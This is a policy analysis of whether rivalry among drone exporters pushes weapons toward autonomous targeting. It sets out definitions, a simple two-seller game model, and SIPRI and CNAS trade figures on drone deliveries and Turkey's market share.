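# Competition among drone exporters and autonomous targeting

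## The claim that arms sellers drive autonomy, and the terms needed to test it

Military drones are uncrewed aircraft used for surveillance and attack. Companies in many countries make them, and many of these companies sell abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* reports that production and exports of missiles and armed drones are far higher than before, because of current wars and because governments are refilling or enlarging their arsenals. A person usually still chooses what an armed drone strikes, but software can make that choice instead. One explanation for why drone makers offer such software is that they are trying to outsell each other.

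Suppose a company sells an attack drone whose operator must approve every target, and the next version adds a mode in which the drone finds and attacks targets without approval. Perhaps a foreign competitor had demonstrated such a mode at a trade fair, and the company feared losing its next export order. Or perhaps a customer that kept losing drones to radio jamming asked for a mode that needs no link, and would have asked even if the company had no competitors. The finished product looks the same in both cases, but the cause affects which remedy would work. An agreement among exporters might slow a change caused by rivalry, though it would do much less about a change that customers need badly enough to build for themselves.

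### What counts as autonomous targeting

Autonomous targeting means that a weapon both selects and attacks a target from sensor data without a person approving that particular target. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same test in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, it strikes when readings of heat, shape, movement or radio emissions match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user cannot know beforehand which object the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets the definition.

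*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) explains that the word "select" is ambiguous. Even with a highly autonomous weapon, a person normally chooses the class of target, and the machine then finds a member of that class. There is no settled account of whether "selection" covers both steps or only the machine's. The machine's step is the relevant one for a question about products, because a drone that needs an operator to pick out the individual vehicle differs from one that does not, regardless of who wrote the list of permitted vehicle types.

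Governments have drawn a similar line in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Under a December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a weapon can meet the definition even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Paragraph 25 of the report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 covers any combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair distinguishes a particular formation that military personnel have identified from a category within which the system finds its own objects. People therefore select the targets when the order is to hit the four vehicles parked at a certain crossroads, but the machine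 selects them when the order is to hit any tank in the valley.

The chair also put on record that the test is what a system can do. The group had considered wording about a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. This matters for exports because a drone sold with its approval step switched on still meets a test of capability if a setting can switch that step off, even if the buyer never touches the setting. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, called this kind of autonomy "latent". An exporter sells the capability and the buyer decides how to use it, so evidence that sellers are adding autonomous modes does not establish that any army uses those modes in attacks.

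Earlier drafts of paragraph 25 required the parts of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, points out that a loose network could therefore qualify, with one sensor finding the target, another node checking it and a weapon somewhere else carrying out the strike. A buyer could assemble such a network from several sellers' goods, none of which would be an autonomous weapon on its own. Sales records that list drones by model would not show the network.

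### One strike mission, step by step

Several kinds of software perform "autonomous" tasks during an attack, and sales literature can easily blur the differences between them. A hypothetical mission shows when each is used. An army unit wants to destroy howitzers somewhere behind the enemy's front line.

Decision-support software informs a decision to use force but applies none itself, which is why both Sari and the ICRC distinguish it from autonomous weapons. For example, a program at headquarters might search satellite images and intercepted radio traffic and rank three woods where enemy guns may be hidden, leaving an officer to choose one. An army that buys this program has not bought a weapon that picks its own targets. The software can still cause harm, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the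 two technologies because both change the role people play in decisions about force.

The unit launches a drone that uses autonomous navigation, following programmed map points to the wood. The drone may fly the whole way without a pilot steering it, but people still choose the target.

Human confirmation is a design or rule under which a person must approve each target before an attack. For example, a drone's recognition software might mark a shape in the camera picture that resembles a howitzer, and the operator would study the picture before approving the attack.

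Terminal guidance steers a weapon in the last part of its flight, usually after a person has picked the target. For example, if jamming breaks a drone's radio link in the last seconds of its dive, software can keep a gun that a person has approved as the target in the centre of the picture and steer the drone onto it. By the ICRC's definition, "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous.

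In autonomous targeting, the same mission runs without the pause for approval. Before launch, the operator enters "howitzer" and the borders of a search area. When the drone arrives and the software finds a match, the drone dives before anyone has looked at the picture. The camera, the recognition software and the steering may all be the same as before.

Real designs do not always fit neatly into either terminal guidance or target selection. If the link fails, the approved howitzer then disappears under the trees, and the software switches to a different one nearby, it has selected a target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), an article on military uses of the technology, discusses "last mile targeting" for weapons that have limited autonomy or have lost contact with their operators, a phrase that could describe either case. When a brochure promises a hit after loss of signal, buyers and researchers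 still have to find out which kind of product is on offer.

Bode and Watts reproduce a five-step scale of human control that runs from a person deliberating over each target to no direct human involvement. One step before the autonomous end, the system selects a target and gives a person a limited time to veto the attack. This report counts that as autonomous targeting because no one has to confirm the attack, although Bode and Watts place it with systems that still have a human "on the loop".

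The definition also misses some losses of human control. Bode and Watts argue that sensor-based targeting can make human control "more nominal than meaningful". A seller could keep the approval button but compete by giving operators fewer seconds to press it. Competition would then erode human judgement without producing a weapon that counts as autonomous.

### The weapons concerned

A loitering munition is an expendable flying weapon that can circle an area before diving onto a target. Bode and Watts cite earlier research that found manufacturers in as many as 24 countries. When they wrote in 2023, makers advertised most of these weapons as needing an operator's authorisation to strike. The best-known exception was the Harpy, an older design that Israel Aerospace Industries built to attack air-defence radars and that many writers describe as an autonomous weapon. It was unclear whether any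 force had used it in an autonomous mode. The Harpy's age is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which each generation of drones needs people less than the last.

A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes on impact, often at long range and against preset coordinates. SIPRI describes the type as increasingly similar to a short-range missile. If someone enters the coordinates of a power station before launch, that person has selected the target, not the drone. These drones are still easy to mistake for autonomous weapons because they may fly long distances without a pilot.

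Crews on the ground pilot large reusable drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and choose their targets. Most of the evidence on drone exports concerns remotely piloted aircraft of this sort. It can show that drones are spreading and who sells them to whom, but not, on its own, that targeting is becoming autonomous.

Autonomous targeting is also not new to the export trade. Sari gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 and that more than twenty other states later adopted. It shoots down incoming missiles and aircraft without operator input during the engagement, in places where civilians are mostly absent. The current concern is mobile weapons that attack vehicles, buildings or people on land, where a stored target profile is a much poorer guide to what the weapon may lawfully hit.

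### Export rivalry and what resembles it

Export rivalry here means competition between firms in different countries for the same foreign order. It differs from an arms race, in which a state builds a weapon because an opposing state has it or may soon have it. An arms race doesn't require trade, since two hostile countries that made all their own drones and sold none could still push each other towards autonomous targeting. A sign of an arms race would be an autonomous targeting mode that appears first in a country's own forces, perhaps in a version that the government refuses to let anyone export.

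Firms also compete for home orders. Two companies bidding for a contract from their own defence ministry may each add autonomy to beat the other, and the winner may later export the drone. Competition for the home contract, rather than for foreign customers, would then have produced the feature. Researchers can look for evidence of this in the original tender.

Governments use arms sales to gain influence. A government may approve a sale, lend the buyer the money or give the weapons away because it wants a base, a vote or an ally, and it may do so at a loss. It fears that the buyer will turn to a competing patron. This competition for influence can speed the spread of drones without giving anyone a reason to change how the drones select targets.

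In practice, the motives mix. A ministry may pay for a drone to match an enemy's, the maker may then look for foreign customers to spread the cost, and diplomats may help sell it. The claim about exporters concerns only the autonomy that drones would lack without competition for foreign orders.

Governments also take part in that contest by granting or refusing export licences, which a company normally needs before it can ship a weapon. A licence is permission from the exporter's own government to send a particular item to a particular foreign recipient. In the United States, the State Department licenses most weapons, while the Commerce Department handles most goods with both civil and military uses. International arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement on missiles and large drones, guide these decisions but do not issue licences. A firm and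 its government may therefore disagree about a sale, and either may be the more willing.

Diplomats have come close to writing a common rule on transfers. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 included a clause under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. By the September 2026 session, the chair had removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacture, among other things, because delegations could not agree on how binding its language should be. In a United Nations (2026) transcript, Austria and Brazil express regret, and Armenia says it would have welcomed text on transfers and on the risk of diversion to other users. Türkiye, whose companies make loitering munitions, stated that nothing in the report should affect states' legitimate research, development and industrial activities. This shows a producer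 protecting its industry, but it does not show that export competition shapes what the industry builds. In November the convention's member states failed to agree on a mandate for treaty negotiations, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. National governments still decide on individual sales.

### Four premises

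The claim that sellers' rivalry drives autonomous targeting is really several claims, which can fail separately:

1. Sellers in different countries compete for the same foreign buyers.
2. More autonomy in targeting wins sales.
3. Those buyers would not have required the autonomy anyway.
4. If one seller holds back, another makes the sale.

Trade records can test whether sellers compete. Contested sales, where the buyer could choose among suppliers from different countries, would suggest that they do. A market made up largely of tied transfers (deliveries of military aid or allied supplies for which sellers did not bid against each other) would suggest that they don't, as would one in which most buyers had a single realistic supplier. The claim also requires competition over autonomous systems, because even fierce competition to sell remotely piloted aircraft shows only that the conditions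 for rivalry over autonomy exist.

The premise that autonomy wins sales would be less plausible if buyers regularly chose less autonomous drones because they were cheaper, arrived sooner or came with fewer political conditions. It would be even less plausible if buyers' contracts required a human to confirm targets. Advertising is weaker evidence for or against the premise, since it reflects what sellers believe customers want, or what they would like regulators and the public to hear.

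The hardest thing to establish is whether buyers would have required the autonomy anyway, because no one can observe the same buyers with only one seller. Some evidence does exist. A notice for a March 2026 SIPRI event, on a meeting page of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes procurement as the stage at which states specify how people and machines are to interact. A written requirement for autonomous targeting that predates any seller's offer would count against the claim that sellers drive autonomy. So would an army developing autonomous targeting itself, or the same capability appearing in a country whose only supplier faced no foreign rival. Dates can mislead, however, because an officer may write the requirement after watching a seller's demonstration, and the tender would not show the seller's influence.

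The last premise holds where there is supplier substitution, meaning that a buyer refused by one exporter obtains a comparable weapon from another supplier. It fails if refused buyers go without, wait for years or settle for something clearly worse. To be comparable, the replacement must have similar targeting capabilities. If a government cannot buy one remotely piloted drone and buys another, it has replaced the aircraft, but we cannot conclude anything about autonomy from that purchase.

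The premise that a competitor will take a refused order matters mainly for remedies. Rivalry can push a company towards autonomy if its managers believe the premise, even if they are wrong. If refused buyers usually go without, a single government can keep autonomous drones from some buyers by withholding export licences. If they usually find another seller, that government needs the other exporting governments to withhold licences too, even if customers' needs alone led companies to develop autonomy.

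## How rivalry for sales could make weapons more autonomous

Auterion (2024), a Swiss-American software company, gave two reasons for selling weapons technology when it launched Skynode S, a small drone computer. It said the product would help American manufacturers "outpace Chinese competitors", and that customers' needs and requests had driven its move into military products. Both reasons may well be true, but only the first concerns rivalry.

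Supply push is the part of a product change that comes from rivalry between sellers and would be absent if the same buyers faced only one seller. Demand pull is the part that comes from what buyers need or require, however many sellers there are. Economists who study innovation draw a slightly different contrast, between demand and "technology push", where new science or engineering makes a product possible. Mowery and Rosenberg, in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticised studies that credited market demand with "calling forth" most inventions. Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona (2012), in *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, mapped the most influential articles on the subject and concluded that demand is a source of innovation, but that firms need particular competences to match technology to it. Cheap image-recognition chips are an example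 of technology push. A company with no competitors could use them too, so their arrival in drones is not evidence of supply push.

### What a seller gains by adding autonomy

First-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot flies by watching the camera picture, are usually quadcopters with much the same frame, motors and battery, so their makers need some other way to stand out. The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, sells an FPV drone called the Lupynis-10 with built-in terminal guidance. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the drone's price on Ukraine's Brave1 Marketplace as 20,500 hryvnias (about $480), comparable to most similar drones without autonomy, so the buyer in effect pays nothing extra for the guidance. Autonomy clearly sets this drone apart from its competitors, but the example comes from the home market, and the operator still picks the target. There is no documented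 case of a company adding autonomous targeting to win a particular foreign order.

Autonomy can also reduce the buyer's need for trained operators. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, compares a fully autonomous drone to a grenade that any soldier with basic skills could use. Auterion offers Nemyx, software that coordinates several drones at once. According to the company's account in Janes (2026), one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets in a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026.

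Terminal guidance reduces the piloting skill an army has to teach. It does less to reduce the number of operators it needs, because an operator who must study an image before each attack can handle only as many drones as there is time to check. A seller who wants to promise more drones per operator therefore has a reason to shorten or remove the check. It is unknown whether this has decided any export sale. Ease of use also helps sell simpler drones. Yıldırım (2026), in *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı*, reports that the Turkish firm Skydagger exports to more than 30 countries, and names quick set-up and simple handling as selling points of its FPV model.

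Jamming gives sellers a more concrete argument for autonomy. The Fourth Law's guidance module, TFL-1, takes control for the last 500 metres of flight, where a drone that has lost its radio link would otherwise probably miss. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures investment to advance drone AI for Ukraine* (2026) reports the company's claim that the module raises the success rate of missions two- to fourfold and adds about 10 per cent to the cost of a drone. If those figures are right, the drone cost per successful mission falls to between 28 and 55 per cent of what it was. Even a company with no competitors would presumably offer such a module, since customers would pay for it.

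Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Skydagger's FPV drone uses a sturdier radio link, which leaves the pilot in control. Jamming is a reason for autonomous targeting only if the link is likely to fail before anyone has seen the target.

Combat use works as advertising because it is hard to fake and buyers cannot test a drone in war before buying it. Tank, Funaiole and colleagues (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports*, credit Turkish drones with short delivery times, low costs and proven performance in combat, but do not list autonomy among the advantages. Shield AI, an American company, spent eight months of 2024 modifying its V-BAT surveillance drone until it passed Ukrainian jamming tests. Fortune (2025) connects the drone's success in Ukraine and with the US Coast Guard and Marines to the company's $5.6 billion valuation.

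Firms compete openly over this kind of proof. In July 2025 The Fourth Law released a video of TFL-1 in use at the front. Azhnyuk said the company decided to show a real-world example because Anduril, an American arms company, had publicised its product without any. This competition encourages companies to get a new mode into a war early. It may also slow them down, because customers who trust combat records will prefer an older version with a combat record to a newer mode without one.

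A supplier can start building a combat record without winning a contested sale. In July 2026, Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones to Ukraine, equipped with Skynode S for terminal guidance. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who says that the German government is paying. Although this delivery is a tied transfer, Auterion can show the results to other customers.

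Exports can also pay for development that home orders could not support. Baykar, Turkey's largest drone maker, reports revenue of $2.5 billion in 2025, with 88 per cent from exports and about $300 million from home. The company has paid for all its projects since 2003 from its own resources and, according to Yeni Şafak's *Turkish UAV maker Baykar’s exports put executives at top of taxpayers list*, had no order guarantees or development subsidies from the state. Its recent work includes the K2, a one-way attack drone. Ten K2s flew together in an autonomous formation test, according to Yeni Akit's *Selçuk Bayraktar paylaştı* (2026). In May 2026 Baykar signed an agreement with an Indonesian company covering 12 Kızılelma combat aircraft, which *SAHA 2026* (Kadidal and Sharma, 2026) describes as autonomous.

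By Baykar's account, foreign customers have paid for most of its research. A profitable exporter can spend its money on whatever its managers believe in, so this funding doesn't show that customers asked for autonomy or that Baykar added it to beat a competitor. Neither example shows an aircraft selecting its own targets.

The size of the export market may also affect how many arms makers survive to compete. In the model that Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues present in *Military Procurement, Industry Structure and Regional Conflict*, the concentration of the arms industry depends partly on the relative size of the market in countries that make no arms.

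American start-ups often face the opposite problem to Baykar's. Morgan explains in *Harnessing Innovation* that new products cannot be sold through Foreign Military Sales, the government-to-government channel, unless they are "programs of record" in the Pentagon's acquisition system. Direct sales often stall in licensing. Foreign partners then go without or buy from companies in other countries. These start-ups therefore tend to win a domestic order before they export, and they cannot easily use exports to finance a capability that the Pentagon has not adopted.

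### Autonomy sold separately from the drone

A drone maker no longer has to write its own autonomy software. The Fourth Law supplies modules and software licences to dozens of manufacturers and to government customers. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, reports that one of these manufacturers, Vyriy, has put a drone with the TFL-1 module into mass production. On its *Drone manufacturers* page, Auterion promises manufacturers a faster route to market. Shield AI (2025), announcing a deal with Korea Aerospace Industries, called autonomy "complex and costly" to develop and offered its Hivemind software as a way to avoid the expense. A company representative told Janes that fitting Hivemind to another platform had taken six to eight weeks. Aircraft fitted with Hivemind so far include a modified F-16, General Atomics' MQ-20 drone and an Airbus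 helicopter.

This trade can make a technical lead less valuable to a drone maker. If an outside software supplier offers a competitor's new feature within two months, a company that has fallen behind can catch up before the next tender. The supplier can sell to both companies, and it gains sales when manufacturers fear being the only one without the feature.

Software also lets a weapon change after delivery. Auterion (2025) introduced Nemyx as an app that any compatible drone can receive through a software upgrade. At the time, the company was shipping more than 33,000 Skynode units to Ukraine and expected worldwide deliveries to pass 50,000 within six months. All of these units could take the upgrade. The Fourth Law's module also accepts updates over the air (Startup Reporter, *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*). An army could therefore buy a drone for its terminal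 guidance and receive a more autonomous mode a year later, without holding another competition between drone makers.

No public record shows a supplier using an update to turn delivered drones that needed human confirmation into drones that select their own targets. Auterion's launch video shows a swarm attacking two tanks at once, but the company did not say in its announcement whether a person had approved each target. In December 2025, it linked eight FPV munitions and two fixed-wing drones from different manufacturers in a demonstration for government customers in Munich, where human operators guided the swarm, according to Auterion (2025). The Fourth Law lists "autonomous search and destroy" on its public roadmap, two steps after the terminal guidance it already sells, and its existing customers would be an obvious market.

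Fleets that mix drones from several companies could make buyers less dependent on any one seller. DroneLife (2025) reports Auterion's claim that a common operating system reduces lock-in to one vendor. Dronecode, an open-source drone project, promotes a shared language for aircraft, payloads and command systems from any company. If switching becomes easy, sellers have to keep competing after the first contract. A buyer who dislikes a new autonomous mode could also switch to software without it.

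### Two sellers and one contract

A simple example separates the effect of rivalry from that of demand. Two sellers compete for a fixed-price contract worth 100 to the winner. Each can add autonomous targeting for 10, which it must spend before the buyer decides and does not recover if it loses. The sellers have equal chances of winning if both or neither add it, but if only one does, that seller wins with probability p.

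If the rival leaves autonomy out, a seller who also leaves it out can expect to earn 50, while one who adds it can expect 100p − 10, where p is the chance that a seller with autonomy beats one without it. Adding autonomy is more profitable if p is above 0.6. If the rival has added autonomy, a seller who also adds it can expect 50 − 10 = 40, while one who leaves it out can expect 100(1 − p), so adding it is again more profitable if p is above 0.6. When p is above 0.6, then, each seller does better by adding autonomy whatever the other does. For a contract worth V and a cost of c, the condition is p > 1/2 + c/V.

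At p = 0.8, a seller's expected earnings are:

| Seller's choice | Rival leaves autonomy out | Rival adds autonomy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leaves autonomy out | 50 | 20 |
| Adds autonomy | 70 | 40 |

Both exporters add autonomy and earn 40 each instead of 50, because each spends 10 just to keep the same chance of winning. They would gain from a pact to leave autonomy out, but either could then raise its own earnings from 50 to 70 by breaking the pact.

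Suppose instead that the same buyer has only one possible seller, who will get the contract with or without autonomy. That seller adds autonomy only if the buyer will pay more than 10 extra for it. If the buyer would pay only 6 extra, the lone seller leaves autonomy out, although two competing sellers would include it. Supply push is the difference between those two outcomes. If the buyer would pay 15 extra, the lone seller adds autonomy too, so rivalry makes no difference.

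The probability p reflects the buyer's preference. When the buyer does not care about autonomy, p is 0.5 and a seller that adds it wastes 10. At p = 0.55 the buyer leans towards autonomy, but too weakly for the seller to recover the cost. Rivalry can amplify a preference, so that a buyer gets a feature for which it would not have paid the full cost, but only if the buyer already has some preference for that feature.

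In the example, scarce operators, jamming and a good combat record raise p. Export orders spread the cost of the software, so if it serves ten contracts of this size, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.51. Bought-in modules also lower the threshold, because a manufacturer can wait to pay for them until it has drones to deliver. If the seller spends the 10 only after winning, the threshold is about 0.56, and at p = 0.8 both sellers add autonomy and each expects to earn 45.

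### Price, politics and distrust

This example depends heavily on the fixed price. Some of the clearest research on this concerns hospitals, because the American Medicare programme pays them set prices and they have to attract patients in other ways. Gaynor (2006), in *What Do We Know About Competition and Quality in Health Care Markets?*, found that in theory competition raises quality when regulated prices exceed the cost of serving one more patient. When firms choose both price and quality, competition could raise or lower quality.

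Arms makers usually can cut their prices. If a buyer would pay 6 for autonomy that costs 10 to add, a seller without the feature could offer a discount of 7 instead. The buyer would prefer the discount, and the seller would spend less on it than on adding autonomy. Supply push then disappears, because the buyer gets autonomy only when it is worth more than it costs, just as with a single seller. *Price competition in a model of arms trade* (Garcia-Alonso, 1999) treats exporters as competing on price, with weapons that are imperfect substitutes. *Rising Demands and Proliferating Supply* (Sanders and Holderness, 2023) calls affordable cost a distinguishing feature of many military drones. Supply push is therefore most plausible where a buyer has a set budget and asks which company can offer the most for it.

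Even with fixed prices, more sellers do not necessarily lead to more autonomy. If ten equal sellers each spend 10 on the feature, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 and expects to earn nothing after costs. A seller who left autonomy out would do better if it had any chance of winning. Katz (2013) showed in *Provider competition and healthcare quality* that having more health-care providers can similarly lower quality when prices are fixed. For competition to improve quality, buyers also have to be able to judge it, a condition that the OECD includes in its account of competition between hospitals. An army can measure a drone's range in an afternoon but can hardly know before a war how well the recognition software works against camouflage, so sellers may compete over impressive demonstrations instead.

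Competition could reduce autonomy if it replaces a monopolist that sells one drone design to many armies. Gaynor describes a model by the economist Michael Spence in which a monopolist judges quality by its value to the marginal customer, the one only just willing to buy. If that customer is an army whose drones keep getting jammed, the monopolist may put more autonomy into every drone than its customers on average think is worth paying for.

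Politics also weakens the mechanism. *The Economics of the International Arms Trade*, by Levine, Sen and Smith, models suppliers who care about a sale's security consequences as well as the money. Buyers have political motives too. Suppose the product decides three contracts in ten, and the other seven go to the seller whose government the buyer wants to please, with each seller equally likely to be favoured. A seller that would win 80 per cent of contests on merit by adding a feature then wins 59 per cent overall (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5). That is just under the threshold, so neither seller adds the feature.

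The example takes p as given, but a sale to one country may change what its enemy wants. *Consumption Externalities and Product Quality* (Banerjee and Hirao, 1995) models several producers selling arms to two hostile countries. In the model, more intense competition among the producers led both countries to build up their forces, but this did not affect either country's welfare if their demand was symmetric. Under certain conditions, it also led every seller to raise quality. The model concerns weapons in general, but if autonomy counts as quality, a first sale won through rivalry could raise p for the next buyer.

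Some buyers may distrust autonomous targeting, which would put p below 0.5. At p = 0.3, a seller who adds it when a rival doesn't can expect 20 instead of 50. Rivalry would then reward companies for keeping a person in charge, and some companies stress that they do. *Shield AI and Destinus Partner to Integrate Hivemind Across* (ASDNews, 2025), which announces Shield AI's partnership with the European drone maker Destinus, describes Hivemind as augmenting human decision-makers.

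A buyer may also want one kind of autonomy but not another. When Shield AI and Singapore's air force announced a wider partnership at the Singapore Airshow in February 2026, the Singaporean side told ASDNews (2026) that it would "continue to leverage market solutions" to use autonomy more widely. In such a country, p may be well above 0.6 for a drone that flies itself through jamming but could be below 0.5 for one that picks its own targets. A company that sells both capabilities as "autonomy" may not find out which one led to the order.

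## How much of the drone trade is competitive

Sellers can compete on autonomy only when a buyer is free to choose between them. Between 2022 and 2025, most of the military drones in the public trade records went to Ukraine or Russia from governments backing one side of the war. The share of the trade open to competition was therefore small by number of drones, but probably much larger by value.

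### What the trade figures count

The main public source is SIPRI's Arms Transfers Database. SIPRI's *Sources and methods* sets a minimum loaded weight of 150 kg for drones. This minimum does not apply to loitering munitions and one-way attack drones, because SIPRI treats them as missiles. The database excludes commercial models and small FPV drones, which armies in Ukraine use in enormous numbers. SIPRI's *Coverage*, an earlier version of the rules, set the minimum for surveillance drones at 20 kg, so older drone counts are hard to compare with newer ones.

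SIPRI's database covers gifts, leases of three months or more and production under licence as well as ordinary sales. An entry may note that a delivery was military aid, but SIPRI does not list losing bids among the details it records. Researchers therefore have to use the record of who supplied whom to infer which sales were contested.

Most components and all technology transfers are also missing. The Skynode computers that Auterion ships to Ukraine and The Fourth Law's guidance modules would not appear, although these are the products that make a drone more autonomous. For complete drones, an entry gives the model and a short description, which will rarely show whether the buyer received a version that can pick its own targets.

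### Deliveries from 2022 to 2025

*SIPRI* (Δημητράτος 2026), an article on the Greek defence site OnAlert, gives the number of drones that the largest exporters delivered over these four years. The last row of the table comes from subtraction.

| Exporter | Drones delivered | Known destinations |
|---|---:|---|
| United States | 7,592 | 95% to Ukraine |
| Iran | 6,800 | 99% to Russia |
| Germany | 1,000 | Not given |
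| Poland | 690 | Not given |
| Turkey | 381 | 28 countries |
| All others | 359 | Not given |

The article gives 16,822 as the combined drone sales of the United States and Iran, and 86 per cent as their share of world exports. But the two countries' figures add up to 14,392, which is 86 per cent of 16,822. So 16,822 is almost certainly the world total, and the last row of the table depends on this being correct.

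*Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, SIPRI's annual fact sheet (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), cannot show how much of the drone trade is competitive because it does not count individual drones. It measures all major arms in "trend-indicator values", which SIPRI bases on production costs and performance. One new F-15 fighter for Qatar scores 75 million, so a few thousand cheap drones add little to the totals. The fact sheet does show the same pattern, with Russia taking 73 per cent of Iran's arms exports in 2021–25 and Ukraine receiving more arms than any other country.

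About 7,212 American drones went to Ukraine and 6,732 Iranian drones went to Russia. That leaves 2,878 drones, or 17 per cent of the total, outside the two main wartime flows. If every German and Polish drone also went to Ukraine, 1,188 remain, or 7 per cent.

The evidence on those German and Polish deliveries is indirect. George and colleagues found that 94 per cent of Poland's arms exports went to Ukraine, so most of the 690 drones probably did too. But 690 small loitering munitions could have gone elsewhere without noticeably changing that percentage, because tanks and artillery dominate it. The evidence for Germany is weaker. Ukraine was its largest customer but took only 24 per cent of its arms exports, all as aid, and that figure doesn't show where the drones went. If the Polish drones went to Ukraine and the German ones did not, the share outside wartime supply would be 13 per cent.

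These percentages are best treated as upper limits on the share of recorded deliveries that exporters competed for. The American flow was clearly a tied transfer. In SIPRI's figures, military aid to Ukraine and total deliveries to Ukraine each made up 9.4 per cent of all US arms exports, so practically everything the United States sent was aid. American companies may well have competed for the Pentagon orders behind that aid, but those orders came from a domestic customer. Russia paid Iran for at least some of its drones, but could hardly have put the order out to international tender.

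The remaining drones also include tied transfers. For example, Turkey has promised Bosnia two TB2s as a gift. Several of the smaller exporters in the last row probably sent drones to Ukraine, since Ukraine received 69 per cent of Czech arms exports and 50 per cent of Danish ones. Some other buyers had only one realistic supplier.

The contested share can also rise without any increase in competition. Δημητράτος reports that American deliveries fell to 402 drones in 2025, while Iran delivered 2,002, and attributes the American fall to reduced supplies to Ukraine under President Trump. George and colleagues agree that the administration cut aid but warn that greater secrecy in 2025 made American deliveries to Ukraine hard to estimate. If both wartime flows had stopped, the market would have looked almost entirely competitive, even with the same few hundred contested drones a year.

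### Turkey's 65 per cent

Turkey delivered 2.3 per cent of the drones in this count, but Tank and colleagues put its share of the global military drone market at 65 per cent. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

The higher figure appears to come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2024) released a dataset of military drone transfers from 1995 to 1 September 2023. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye leads as top drone supplier*, CNAS found that Turkey, China and the United States had together made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey made 65 per cent of those sales, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent.

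That figure is a share of deals by only three countries, which do not include Israel or Iran. Each order counts as one sale, so Albania's order for three TB2s counts the same as Poland's order for 24. The figure also leaves out the expendable drones that make up much of the SIPRI count.

Later versions dropped these limits. Defence Industry Europe's *Türkiye dominates global drone market with 65% share, says Baykar chief* reports a claim by Baykar's chair, Selçuk Bayraktar, that Turkey holds 65 per cent of the world market and Baykar alone nearly 60 per cent. In 2026, Daily Sabah's *Turkish defense gains momentum in reshaped global security landscape* said Turkey supplied about 65 per cent of the armed drones "used worldwide". A count of sales cannot establish that share, because the drones in use include American, Chinese and Israeli fleets that were never exported.

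The SIPRI figures nevertheless support a large Turkish share of reusable drone deliveries. Δημητράτος reports that expendable drones made up 97 per cent of deliveries in 2022–25, which would leave about 505 reusable aircraft. If all 381 Turkish drones were reusable, Turkey delivered roughly three quarters of these (65 to 91 per cent, allowing for rounding). If only the TB2s (58 per cent of the Turkish total, or about 221 aircraft) were reusable, its share was about 44 per cent.

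| What is being measured | Period | Turkey's share |
|---|---|---:|
| All major arms, by SIPRI's volume measure | 2021–25 | 1.8% |
| Drones delivered, including expendable ones | 2022–25 | 2.3% |
| Drones delivered, without the US–Ukraine and Iran–Russia flows or any German and Polish drones | 2022–25 | 32% |
| Reusable drones delivered | 2022–25 | about 44–75% |
| Armed-drone sales by Turkey, China and the United States | 2018–23 | 65% |

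Value would be the best measure of what sellers stand to gain, but it is the hardest to obtain, and SIPRI warns that its volume scores are not prices. Individual contracts give some idea of value. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or nearly $16 million per aircraft. At that rate, 221 TB2s would bring in about $3.5 billion. A one-way attack drone costs a tiny fraction of that $16 million, so counting the two equally hides most of the money in the contested market.

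### Where sellers meet

The clearest evidence of competition is in buyers' fleets. *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list that the British campaign group Drone Wars updated in November, covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones such as the Reaper and the TB2. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have obtained their first armed drones of this kind from Turkey, and eight countries that already had some have bought Turkish ones too.

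At least nine countries on the list have both Chinese and Turkish drones delivered or on order: Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Nigeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. The Chinese aircraft often came first. Saudi Arabia ordered Chinese CH-4 and Wing Loong drones in 2014 and signed a large contract for Baykar's Akıncı in 2023. Indonesia flew CH-4s, cancelled its own armed drone in 2022, and ordered 12 Anka drones from Turkish Aerospace Industries the next year. China's exports in this class declined after Turkey took over the market, according to Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). One exporter's sales falling as another's rise in the same countries is consistent with competition, though a mixed fleet does not prove that two companies bid for the same order.

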